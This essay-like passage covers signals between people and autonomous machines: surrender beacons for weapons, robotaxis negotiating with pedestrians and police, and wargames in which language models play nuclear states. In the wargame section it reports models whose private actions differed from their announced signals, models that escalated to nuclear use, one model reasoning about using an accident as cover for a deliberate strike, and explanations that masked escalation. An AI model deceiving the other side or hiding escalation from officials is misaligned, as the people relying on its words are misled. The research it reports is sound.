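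A commander who thinks that killing someone who has surrendered is twice as bad as letting a fighter escape will find halting worthwhile only if at least a third of the signs are genuine. With 10 genuine surrenders, that is no longer true once more than 20 fighters fake the sign. He will then want to switch off the halt, and the 10 who meant it will lose its protection. He may not legally ignore a clear surrender just because other people have cheated. But if nine signs in ten are false, he can argue that the sign no longer clearly shows an intention to surrender.

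A small penalty for showing the sign does little to deter copying. Suppose a fighter gains 50 points by escaping and loses 5 by showing the sign. He then benefits from copying it if the weapon halts for more than one sign in ten. The commander could prevent copying by having the weapon ignore nine signs in ten at random, but it would then attack nine in ten of the people who really surrendered. For the weapon to halt every time without attracting copies, the penalty would have to exceed 50 points.

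### Making it costly to copy

Using the sign needs to be a burden mainly for those who want to keep fighting. Making it more burdensome for everyone would not help, because it would also make surrender harder for people who want to surrender.

Disarming comes closest to a signal that only someone who is really surrendering would give. The weapon could hold fire only when someone had switched on a beacon, left his rifle and walked into the open. Someone who intends to keep fighting loses more by giving up a rifle than someone who has finished with the war. A fighter who expects to die may still fake a surrender, but he would do so without his rifle, so holding fire by mistake would do less harm. He could still hide a pistol or pick up another rifle in the next trench. The rule would also have to exempt the wounded, who may be unable to walk away from their weapons.

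Similarly, someone who wants to be taken prisoner is willing to reveal his position to the captor, while someone who wants to slip away is not. A beacon could report its location until troops arrived. But a fighter could drop it and run, so a drone would have to keep him in view, as Ukrainian drones do when they lead Russians into captivity. The beacon would have to encrypt its position to hide it from the fighter's own side.

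Giving each beacon a serial number and making it work only once could make repeated cheating harder, because a fighter could use it to escape one attack but not a second. A sincere soldier whom nobody came to collect would then have no beacon left for the next drone, though he could still raise his hands. An army also has to detect the cheating. Sparrow notes that a feigned surrender may go unpunished if the enemy destroys a machine that could not transmit its footage. Hinck and colleagues add that an army may never learn that its drone spared a target because of an emblem, in which case it cannot check whether the emblem was justified.

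Prosecution for perfidy is a weaker threat than it seems. Sparrow calls it illegal to feign surrender to a machine and resume fighting once it has left, but Article 37 applies only if the deceiver kills, injures or captures an enemy. Someone who fakes surrender just to escape or to destroy an unmanned drone has done none of these. The case for perfidy is much clearer if he ambushes soldiers who trusted his surrender.

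States could close this gap. Article 38 of the same treaty already prohibits misuse of the red cross and other recognised protective signs, whether or not anyone dies, and a new treaty could give surrender beacons the same status. Devitt and colleagues likewise suggest new legal restrictions on deliberately tricking software that protects people. Even so, the prospect of a trial years later is unlikely to deter a soldier from misusing a beacon when a drone is seconds away.

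### When thousands really surrender

None of these burdens would deter the soldiers in Brian Jones's scenario, whom an enemy orders to surrender in large enough numbers to overload the Americans. They disarm, reveal where they are and fully intend to become prisoners. In his Articles of War essay, Jones concludes that the law of perfidy offers no remedy, because the soldiers deceive no one and surrendering is lawful.

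Jones bases the scenario on earlier mass surrenders that nobody had planned as a tactic. Estimates commonly put the number of Iraqis who surrendered in the 1991 ground campaign at 70,000 or more, and the coalition had to divert troops and transport to deal with them. In 1945 so many Germans surrendered to the Western Allies that the United States invented a category called "Disarmed Enemy Forces", partly to avoid the full duties it owed prisoners of war. He sees this as a warning about how captors behave when overwhelmed.

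A weapon that halts for these soldiers has acted correctly, unlike one that halts for someone feigning surrender. Making it halt less readily would only kill people whom the law protects. Jones instead recommends that armies write guidance for commanders in advance and rehearse the scenario in war games, including how to pick out infiltrators.

Beacons could make the tactic easier, since a whole brigade could surrender at the press of a button to drones many kilometres ahead of the nearest guard. A receiver would also have to separate thousands of simultaneous signals. Hinck and colleagues discuss ways to keep RFID replies from colliding, but only for reading tags on weapons. An army that advanced mainly with machines would have the worst shortage of guards, and so might be the most tempted to find a reason to treat the signals as invalid.

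### How a machine should reply

The soldier also needs the machine to confirm that it has received his signal and is holding fire, and to tell him what to do next. The proposals pay little attention to this, and the digital emblem has to be checkable without its owner noticing. An earlier IETF draft calls this "covert inspection" and compares it to looking at a red cross flag from a distance, which does not alert anyone. If a hospital could tell when someone checked its emblem, it would know that an attack might be coming, and hackers would stop checking. A drone hovering over a trench has usually lost the advantage of surprise already, so it gives up much less by replying.

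Ukraine's pilots reply to a surrendering soldier by moving the drone up and down, which works best if he has seen the instructions. An autonomous weapon would need a reply that soldiers could understand without instructions. It could combine a distinctive light with a spoken message in the soldier's language, so that a deaf or blinded soldier could still perceive it. Armies would have to agree on the light in advance, as states did with the blue light for medical aircraft.

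The light should come on only when the weapon is locked. If the recognition software controlled the light directly, the machine could signal that it was holding fire while another part of the system continued the attack. Wiring the light to the mechanism that locks the weapon would prevent this. The light should stay on for as long as the weapon is locked, because a minute after a single flash, the soldier would not know whether it still was. A drone too close to its target to turn away should not show the light.

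The instructions should be few and easy to obey, such as "stay there", "move away from your weapon" and "follow me". "Stay there" is the safest default if the machine loses its link or nobody is free to collect the prisoner, unless he is in danger where he is. It may also be all a wounded man can do. The machine should not treat a prisoner's failure to obey as a return to the fight, since he may not have understood. URSA's designers faced the same difficulty with pedestrians who ignored a warning.

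After one drone replies to a person who is surrendering, another may still attack him. In Shejaiya, two soldiers who had not heard the order to hold fire killed the third hostage. The drone would therefore have to send the person's position to every friendly unit and weapon nearby, and keep updating it as he moved. A network like PAUSE could carry that message, preferably in a form that his own army could not read.

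Attackers could also fake the reply. A drone might show the light to draw soldiers out of a bunker and then kill them. This would be perfidy, because Article 37 also covers deceiving an enemy into believing that he is entitled to protection. A soldier's own army might use the same light to find out who was willing to desert. A codeword agreed in advance through a hotline would help him tell whether the light was genuine, but someone who had not arranged his surrender would have to take the risk.

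Finally, a reply leaves evidence. Fainchtein and colleagues distinguish between proof that an emblem was available, that the other side retrieved it, and that the other side verified it. If a drone records that it switched on its light in reply, its army can hardly claim afterwards that nobody could have recognised the surrender. Such records would help courts, but they also give armies a reason not to fit the light unless a treaty or a weapons review requires it.

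## Robotaxis, pedestrians and police officers

Surrender beacons are still proposals, but driverless taxis already respond to human signals every day. A pedestrian steps off the kerb to claim the right to cross, or a police officer holds up a palm to stop traffic. Software in the car has to interpret the movement and decide whether to brake, usually without a remote driver.

A pedestrian and a robotaxi also have partly conflicting goals, because each is better off going first but neither gains from a collision. This resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses.

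### Chicken at a crossing

The table gives illustrative payoffs, measured in lost seconds, for a pedestrian and a car that meet where there are no traffic lights. A crash counts as 100 lost seconds and giving way as 4.

| | Car goes | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | Both lose 100 | Pedestrian loses 0, car loses 4 |
| **Pedestrian yields** | Pedestrian loses 4, car loses 0 | Both lose 4 |

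A pedestrian who is sure that the car will yield should go. If he is unsure, he does better to wait when:

chance that the car goes × cost of a crash > cost of waiting

With these numbers, the car would have to go more than 4% of the time to give the pedestrian a reason to wait. If a crash were as bad as losing a million seconds (about 12 days), which is closer to how people treat real traffic, going more than once in 250,000 times would be enough. But if the car never goes, the pedestrian has no reason to wait, however terrible a crash would be.

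Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, turned this single choice into a series of choices, called *sequential chicken*. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, set out the rules:

1. Divide both paths into boxes and number them down to 0, where the paths cross.
2. On each turn, the pedestrian and the car choose a speed at the same moment. SLOW moves them one box and FAST moves them two.
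3. If both are in box 0 or 1 at the same time, both pay the crash penalty.
4. Otherwise, each loses only the time the journey takes.

Neither can stop, swerve or communicate except by changing speed. If the car is *y* boxes away and the pedestrian *x* boxes away, their four possible combinations of moves lead to four new pairs of positions:

(y−1, x−1), (y−1, x−2), (y−2, x−1) or (y−2, x−2)

The present position has the same value as a small game with those four outcomes, so a computer can solve the whole approach by working backwards from the crossing.

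Suppose both are three boxes away. If both choose FAST, they land in box 1 together and crash. If both choose SLOW, they are each two boxes away, and any next moves will put them both in the last two boxes. They avoid a crash only if exactly one of them slows down. Since they have no way to agree on which, the best strategy for each is close to tossing a coin.

When the two sides are further away, they have more turns left to settle who goes first, and each is less likely to slow down on any one turn. This chance therefore rises towards one half as they approach. Once one has slowed down and the other has not, the faster one crosses first. One of them will almost always yield in time, but this is never certain. Fox and colleagues concluded that when position is the only signal, the best strategy for both sides must include some chance of a collision.

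A manufacturer would find it hard to defend a car programmed to risk hitting people so that others would take it seriously. Soni and Fox suggest that the threat could be much milder, such as coming uncomfortably close. But the car would have to carry out a milder threat more often. If a close pass bothers a pedestrian as much as losing 8 seconds, the car in the table would have to keep going more than half the time.

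### Do people exploit cautious cars?

A car that always yields has to wait for everyone who wants to cross. Roboticists call the result the *freezing robot problem*, and Camara and Fox (2022) warn that pedestrians could slow such a car to a complete halt. If people arrive at random, on average one every *g* seconds, and the car needs a clear gap of *T* seconds, the standard formula for its average wait is:

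average wait = g × (e^(T/g) − 1) − T

For a gap of 6 seconds, this gives:

| One pedestrian every | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 1 second | 6 minutes 36 seconds |

The car would manage well on a quiet street but barely move outside a busy station. The formula leaves out people who wave the car through, so it overstates the delay where people are polite.

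Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* predicted that pedestrians in a city of autonomous cars could "cross with impunity", because they would know no drunk or distracted driver was at the wheel. This prediction is plausible but is not evidence. Soni and Fox cite an earlier video study for the claim that people quickly learn to push in front of a robot that always stops. Their own experiment, the first test of sequential chicken with a real autonomous vehicle, provides some direct evidence.

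They asked 27 volunteers to cross the path of a small self-driving vehicle 20 times each. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, and the volunteers had to take small steps, which slowed them to a similar degree. The software used the model to choose between full and half speed. A passenger held down a handle and could stop the vehicle at once by letting go.

As the model predicts, the volunteers were more likely to yield the closer they got. The pedestrian ended up going first in 57% of the 572 recorded moments when pedestrian and vehicle were on course to collide. The experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close, so this result does not show who would go first on a real street.

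In the best fit, a crash counted as only 3 seconds of lost time, although people would presumably give up far more time to avoid being run over. The volunteers knew that the vehicle was slow and that someone could stop it. They may also have been avoiding the discomfort of a near miss more than an injury. Within the last metre, they yielded more often than the model predicts, perhaps because they froze in surprise.

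The passenger had to make three emergency stops in about 540 crossings. In each case the pedestrian admitted deliberately testing the passenger and said they would have been less aggressive without the safety handle. So a few people exploited a guarantee that the vehicle would stop. But the experiment had no comparison vehicle that always yielded, so it cannot show how common this would become once everyone knew about the guarantee.

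Pedestrians can also bluff. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, includes a simulated pedestrian who either crosses or lurches towards the road and stops short. A car that brakes for every lurch loses a few seconds each time. Ignoring someone who does step out is a much worse mistake, so it makes sense to tolerate a good deal of bluffing.

### Displays on the outside of the car

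Fox and colleagues thought that other kinds of signalling might reduce the risk of collision in their model. One option is an external human-machine interface (eHMI), a display such as a light, symbol or line of text that shows pedestrians what the car is about to do. Camara and Fox (2020) describe a European project that observed how drivers and other road users interact, partly to design such displays.

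A display is most useful when the car is already going to yield. Without one, the pedestrian may wait to make sure, and both lose time, as in the bottom right of the payoff table. A message that the car is stopping can prevent this. It should depend on what the brakes are doing, just as a drone's "holding fire" light should depend on the mechanism that locks its weapon. It should also be clear which pedestrian the message is for, since another might take it as an invitation to cross, and it doesn't mean that the car in the next lane will stop.

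The opposite message, that the car will not stop, is less credible because pedestrians who know that the car brakes for anyone in the road can ignore the display and walk. A display can therefore help when the car and the pedestrian only need to coordinate, but it cannot by itself settle who goes first. Traffic lights can, because they give each side priority in turn and both sides have a reason to obey.

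Soni and Fox's vehicle had no display, but the volunteers responded to its changes of speed much as the model predicts. A display would have to improve on what people can already learn from watching the car move. The car's movement was easy to interpret in the experiment's slow, one-to-one encounters, and a display might help more at night or among several vehicles.

### Los Angeles, November 2025

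Police officers have legal authority over a robotaxi, but the car still has to recognise what they are doing. At about 3.40 a.m. on 28 November 2025, Los Angeles police were making a high-risk arrest after chasing a stolen vehicle when a robotaxi drove through the scene with a passenger on board. The car belonged to Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. A video of the incident spread widely online the following week.

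Waymo said the car came to a street blocked by police vehicles and turned into an area that was still open, where other vehicles were also driving (KABC, *Waymo self-driving taxi takes passenger through active police scene in downtown LA*, 2025). The company told ABC News that the car was near the scene for "no more than 15 seconds". The police said they had not yet closed off traffic when the car drove through, and that the car did not affect their tactics (ABC Audio, 2025).

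Both accounts suggest that the car misjudged the scene rather than disobeyed a signal. A human driver who saw officers making an arrest at gunpoint would probably have kept away without being told, although other vehicles were in the area, which suggests that some drivers did not.

### Signals that the car forgot

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes Waymo cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights had gone off or the bus had folded away its stop arm. Waymo had also designed the cars to avoid holding up buses, which may have made them less likely to stay stopped. Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations that led NHTSA to open a new inquiry in November 2026 came after the update.

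In the same month, Waymo recalled its cars over how they respond to police officers and other emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions but then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals and puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo finished installing the correction on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

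In both cases, the cars seem to have recognised the signal and then stopped treating it as binding. Gesture-recognition tests rarely cover this failure, because they usually check whether software can identify a gesture while it is in view. A 12-metre bus passing at 20 kilometres an hour hides an officer for about two seconds. The car has to remember the command for that long, and much longer if a lorry parks in the way.

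An autonomous car also needs to recognise when a command no longer applies. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two stationary Waymos at a junction before she called the police. Whatever had stopped those cars, they needed a way to detect that they could go. A sensible rule for a car stopped by an officer would be to wait until the officer gives a new signal or leaves, and to ask a person for help if it cannot tell whether either has happened.

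Police sometimes signal with their cars rather than with gestures. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 near San Francisco while officers cleared debris. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a Waymo that edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated until officers closed the gap. Officers also hold back traffic by weaving a patrol car slowly across all the lanes with its lights on. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that this confused him when he was new to California, but he slowed down anyway because he thought an officer swerving in front of him was unlikely to want him to speed up.

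Waymo counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and was still working on a permanent fix when it announced the recalls.

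These counts do not give an error rate, because Waymo has not said how many closed lanes or traffic officers its cars passed without trouble. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That can be true despite these incidents, because a car meets an officer directing traffic on only a tiny share of its journeys.

### How a car asks for help

A person can help a robotaxi remotely when its software cannot handle a situation. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes a *remote driver*, who steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time, from a *remote assistant*, who gives it information, advice or a new goal while it continues to drive itself. In the terms used for weapons, a car with a remote driver is remotely operated, while one with only a remote assistant is still autonomous.

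If a car cannot interpret the signals of an officer beside a broken traffic light, it sends a request for help to a remote assistant, along with its camera images and perhaps its speed. The assistant looks at the scene and might tell the car to wait or take a different street. If the car cannot safely continue its journey, the assistant can tell it to come to a stable stop, which the rules call a *minimal risk condition*.

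California requires companies to describe what triggers a request for remote help, how quickly assistants respond, what data they see, and the average and longest delays on the link. The delays matter because a car moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 11 metres a second. But the car can usually slow down or stop while it waits for an answer, which gives the assistant time to look properly.

A car that requests human help only when it is uncertain will not request it if it wrongly determines that an officer has left. Sparrow raised the same problem with weapons that request approval only in doubtful cases.

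### California's emergency channels

Since 1 July 2026, California has given emergency workers ways to reach the company without waiting for the car to ask. The rules are in section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which the legislature added in 2024, and they apply to vehicles with no human operator on board. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*, a company must provide:

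- **A telephone line.** A remote human operator must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds whenever the cars are on public roads.
- **Two-way voice in the car.** An official standing nearby must be able to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds of making a request.
- **A response to geofencing messages.** An official can identify an area that cars must leave or avoid because of an emergency. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must "issue direction to its fleet" to do so.

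On either voice channel, the operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If a car has an override for someone physically present, police and firefighters must have access to it. Heavy goods vehicles are exempt from the in-car voice and override requirements but must still meet the other two.

The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, and the statute sets no deadline for the last car to leave. A car at 40 kilometres an hour could cover 1.3 kilometres in two minutes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that no more cars may enter the area, and that violations can lead to restrictions on a company's permit.

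These channels suit longer emergencies, such as fires, but they would probably not have helped in Los Angeles. The police already had a 24-hour hotline to Waymo, but if the company's figure is right, the car had gone within 15 seconds, half the time an operator now has to answer a call. A geofencing message would have kept the car away only if someone had sent it several minutes earlier, and officers who have just finished a car chase have more urgent tasks. In the first moments of an incident, officers still depend on the car interpreting the scene correctly.

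Pedestrians cannot use the emergency line or send a geofencing message. The law reserves those powers for officials, partly because other people might order the cars off a street for fun. Hogan raises the related problem that a person waving a car through a red light may not be a police officer.

### What would work in combat

The geofencing message is probably the easiest of these ideas to adapt. An army could use one to tell its other drones about a surrender, including which area to leave alone and for how long. But an area large enough to allow for a prisoner's movements may also contain people who are still fighting.

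A surrendering soldier could also benefit from a machine that remembered his signal. If he raises his hands and smoke then hides him, the weapon should not treat him as a new target when he reappears. This is harder than remembering a traffic officer, because the soldier may have picked up a rifle behind the smoke, or the person who emerges may be someone else.

Stopping is rarely as safe for a weapon as for a car. A ground robot can stand still while it signals for help, though the enemy may destroy it. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop at all, and one in its final dive may be unable to turn away. A stopped car can block an ambulance, but stopping out of caution usually just causes a delay. In combat, stopping by mistake may let someone escape who will kill people later.

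Drivers and pedestrians also share traffic rules, police who enforce them, and an interest in avoiding collisions. Enemies share the law of war, but they have no police at the scene to enforce it, and one side may benefit from deceiving the other's machines. The solution to sequential chicken does not work for surrender either. A car may be able to deter pushy pedestrians by sometimes refusing to yield, but an army is not allowed to deter false surrenders by sometimes attacking people who have clearly surrendered.

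Robotaxis also collect more experience than military robots can. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars met an officer directing traffic once a month, the fleet would record about 150 encounters a day. The company could see which ones went wrong and send a correction to every car. Surrenders are much rarer, and armies are unlikely to share recordings of them with their enemies. The recordings are also harder to learn from, because when a robot misses a surrender, the only person who knew what the gesture meant may be dead.

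## Signals between states when machines decide: the RAND wargame and later tests

Governments in a crisis signal to each other by pressing forward or holding back, much as drivers and pedestrians do. A government might send warships towards a disputed island to show that it will fight, then stop them short to show that it would rather not. Until now, officers and ministers have interpreted such moves. If an autonomous vessel meets the warships first, its software may respond before any person has seen them.

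Restraint can be harder to signal than surrender. A soldier can surrender by raising his hands, but a government often shows restraint by not doing something, such as returning fire. Software on the other side would have to detect the missing response and determine whether it was deliberate.

### RAND's wargame

The American research organisation RAND ran a wargame to explore whether making decisions at machine speed would also make a conflict escalate at machine speed. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues reported it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players in a wargame take the roles of governments or commanders and make decisions as a crisis develops. In this scenario, which Wong describes in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China is the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and everyone has AI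 and autonomous systems.

They had speculated that robots might destroy only one another and that nobody would care much. Instead, the conflict escalated until it killed people, and Wong says "it was a different game after that". The machines escalated in ways that people had not expected and could not manage.

The players also put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. This resembles a tactic in the game of chicken, in which a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window so that the other driver has to swerve. A commander who leaves the decision to fire to a machine is telling the enemy that nobody will be there to back down. But the enemy has to know about the setting, and an autonomous boat can look exactly like a remotely operated one. If the enemy does not notice the change, the commander has taken the risk without sending the signal. The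 enemy may also fail to notice when a commander hands control back to people as a sign of restraint.

RAND found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than unmanned ones, probably because attacking a crewed force means killing people. It also found that replacing crewed forces with unmanned ones may not make a commitment to an ally's security look weaker. Both findings can hold if allies care mainly that the forces are there, while enemies care more about the consequences of attacking them.

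RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. This is plausible, but the game could not measure it, because the machines were imagined future systems and someone had to decide how they would behave.

A machine may also never receive the signal. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, one of URSA's advisers, point out that leaders who agree to stop fighting may be unable to recall autonomous systems that are out of contact. They compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which took place because the troops had not heard that a peace treaty had ended the War of 1812.

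### How much one game can show

A single wargame can reveal a possibility that planners missed. Wong cites Thomas Schelling, an economist who designed games at RAND, for the point that even very intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. But one game cannot show how likely an outcome is. Even if the same crisis would escalate out of control in only one game in 20, RAND might have happened to play that one. Different players or different assumptions about the machines might have led to another ending.

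An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that a game played only once or twice is valuable partly for showing how players reach their decisions. By that standard, the players' use of autonomy settings as signals may be RAND's most useful result, because real commanders might think of the same tactic.

Repeating a game under controlled conditions can show more than playing it once. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a series of crisis games in early 2023 as a randomised trial. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the players had at least ten years' experience in national security and that the organisers varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. Comparing the groups can show whether that knowledge changes people's decisions.

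### Language models as players

Researchers can also have language models play the governments, which makes a game much cheaper to repeat. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as national decision-makers. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

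The same year, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Those models are now long out of date.

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, tested three newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played against itself once. On every turn, a model had to:

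1. assess the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's intentions;
2. predict the opponent's next action;
3. choose a public signal stating what it would do, and a private action, which could be different.

Both sides went through these steps at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through conventional operations to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score of up to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory action and told only that model about the change.

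Because Payne recorded signals and actions separately, he could measure how often a model did what it had announced. Claude and GPT-5.2 did so 72–75% of the time, and Gemini 50%. Claude's honesty depended heavily on the stakes:

| Score of Claude's action | As announced | Milder than announced | More aggressive than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200–500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
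| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Sorting the turns by action produces part of this pattern. Few options are more extreme than those in the bottom row, so a signal there that does not match the action will usually be milder than the action. But the sorting does not explain why Claude's signals matched its actions so much less often once the score passed 200.

### Bluffs, restraint and concessions

The models detected one another's past bluffs but could still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced an action scoring 350 on turn 18 but took one scoring 80. On turn 19, Gemini identified a consistent gap between GPT-5.2's announcements and its actions, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, scoring 725, which the accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war.

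GPT-5.2's signal on that last turn was also 725, so it had announced the attack it chose. But since both sides chose at the same time, Gemini apparently could not see the signal before committing. Signals in this experiment therefore served mainly as a record of each player's honesty. They gave the other side little chance to respond to a warning or an offer in time, although allowing such a response is usually the purpose of a signal in a real crisis.

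Restraint was also easy to misread. In another game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude assessed as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and it lost all four that it played against the other models. Its opponents correctly predicted from its restraint that it would not retaliate, so they escalated. A model that recognises a peaceful signal may therefore still escalate, just as a soldier who recognises a surrender may still shoot.

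Payne's experiment could not test whether the models would recognise a concession, because none of them made one in 21 games. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but the mildest action any of them chose was a return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of choices.

Accidents made intentions still harder to read. At least one occurred in 86% of games, and the opponent saw the action but no sign that it was unintended. Some models' reasoning included plans to exploit this. After one of its own accidents, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the opponent might see the accident as part of a calculated strategy, which would provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

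### Does the escalation come from the models or the game?

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubt that this reflects a general tendency of language models. They ran a game between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The AI players avoided war, even when Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

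League and Dawson's players also described their moves freely, while Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson did only a few runs, so they cannot tell whether the goal or the format caused the difference. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, varying one factor at a time. Every one of Payne's games ended with a winner and a loser, which may also help explain why his models never conceded.

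Another comparison found a gap between what models said and what they chose. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of American graduate students had used in four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and Greenland. The models chose the same action as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% of the time in the second.

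All six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round, yet their explanations mostly stressed stability, coordination and reducing risk. An official who read only the explanations could easily miss the escalation. But the students' choices also became more severe, so the developing scenario probably caused some of the change.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that abstract games between models offer limited insight into how real conflicts escalate. The games are much more informative about the advice a government might get if it consulted such a model in a crisis than about how an autonomous patrol boat would act. The boat's software would have to interpret radar and camera data within seconds, probably without first writing an analysis of its opponent.

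### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz and Scharre propose *confidence-building measures*, steps that rival states take to avoid a war neither wants. One precedent they draw on is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, through which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment by their navies and agreed to consult regularly. A similar "international autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave when they meet other countries' forces. States could also give notice before sending such systems into disputed areas, and set up a hotline for incidents.

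CNAS suggests rules about vessels' outward behaviour because other navies can see whether a foreign vessel keeps its distance and gives way, but can't read its software from outside. Ideally, breaking these rules would hurt the state that broke them, just as denying quarter hurts a state by giving its enemy a reason to fight on.

One possible rule is that autonomous systems fire only after someone has fired at them. A state could announce this on its own, and if every state did the same, no machine would shoot first on purpose. It could still shoot first by mistake. Suppose that each of two machines has a 0.1% chance, every time they meet, of taking something harmless for incoming fire. The chance of at least one such mistake in *n* encounters is:

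chance = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^(2n)

For 500 encounters, that is about 63%. The other machine would then return fire, as the rule allows, turning a single mistake into an exchange of fire. A hotline probably could not prevent the exchange, but it could keep it from spreading.

States could also mark their systems with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous the systems are. But a state might lie, or another navy might misunderstand an honest mark. Operators have sometimes misunderstood the automatic functions of their own equipment, and another state's forces would know even less about it. A third option is to keep autonomous systems out of some areas, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner route.

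CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired submarine commander Tom Shugart, recommends focusing on what other states can check. Other states can see an unmanned vessel's position, movements and lights, and compare its broadcasts with their own radar. They cannot easily tell whether it is autonomous or remotely operated, or whether it will shoot back. By this reasoning, marks showing that a system is autonomous and promises to shoot second are among the weaker proposals. Shugart prefers measures such as agreed radio frequencies for talking to unmanned vessels, a ban on blinding their navigation sensors, and a way to show that a vessel is out of control.

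Shugart tested several options with experts in a tabletop game set in the South China Sea around 2030. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused or broke them, which would at least keep American machines from adding to the confusion. Present rules suit unmanned vessels poorly because some require lookouts, which these vessels cannot have, and others cover only vessels with crews.

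The incidents agreement is still only a proposal, and Horowitz describes it as a possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study it. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that a participant in the resulting workshop guessed that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before it. The UN talks on autonomous weapons concern their use in attacks, not chance meetings between rival navies in peacetime.

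### A collision over the Black Sea

In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely operated drone, over the Black Sea and then collided with it. The drone crashed in international waters. CNAS thinks confidence-building measures would probably not have prevented this, because they cannot stop a state that wants to break them.

An incidents agreement could still have changed what happened next by giving both governments a shared standard for judging the pilot's flying and a channel for discussing the crash. The rules would matter more if the drone were armed and autonomous. If it were allowed to fire only when fired upon, someone would have to decide whether a collision counts as being fired upon. Counting it might lead the drone to shoot at a crewed jet after an accidental bump, but excluding it could let pilots ram drones without risking return fire.

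Unmanned boats raise the same question when a warship nudges one aside or takes it in tow. The captain may not even know whose boat it is. The company Saildrone, for example, has operated unmanned boats in the Persian Gulf under contract to the US Navy. An agreed radio frequency would at least let the captain ask who owns the boat, if someone was there to answer.

### Why states may prefer ambiguity

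A government may not want its rivals to know how its machines will behave. A captain who is unsure whether an armed boat will shoot has a reason to stay away, and knowing the exact rule would let the captain go right up to the limit. Shugart notes that an adversary may deliberately provoke an unmanned system to learn about its programming, much as URSA probes people. If the rule were published, the adversary could learn some of this without provoking the system.

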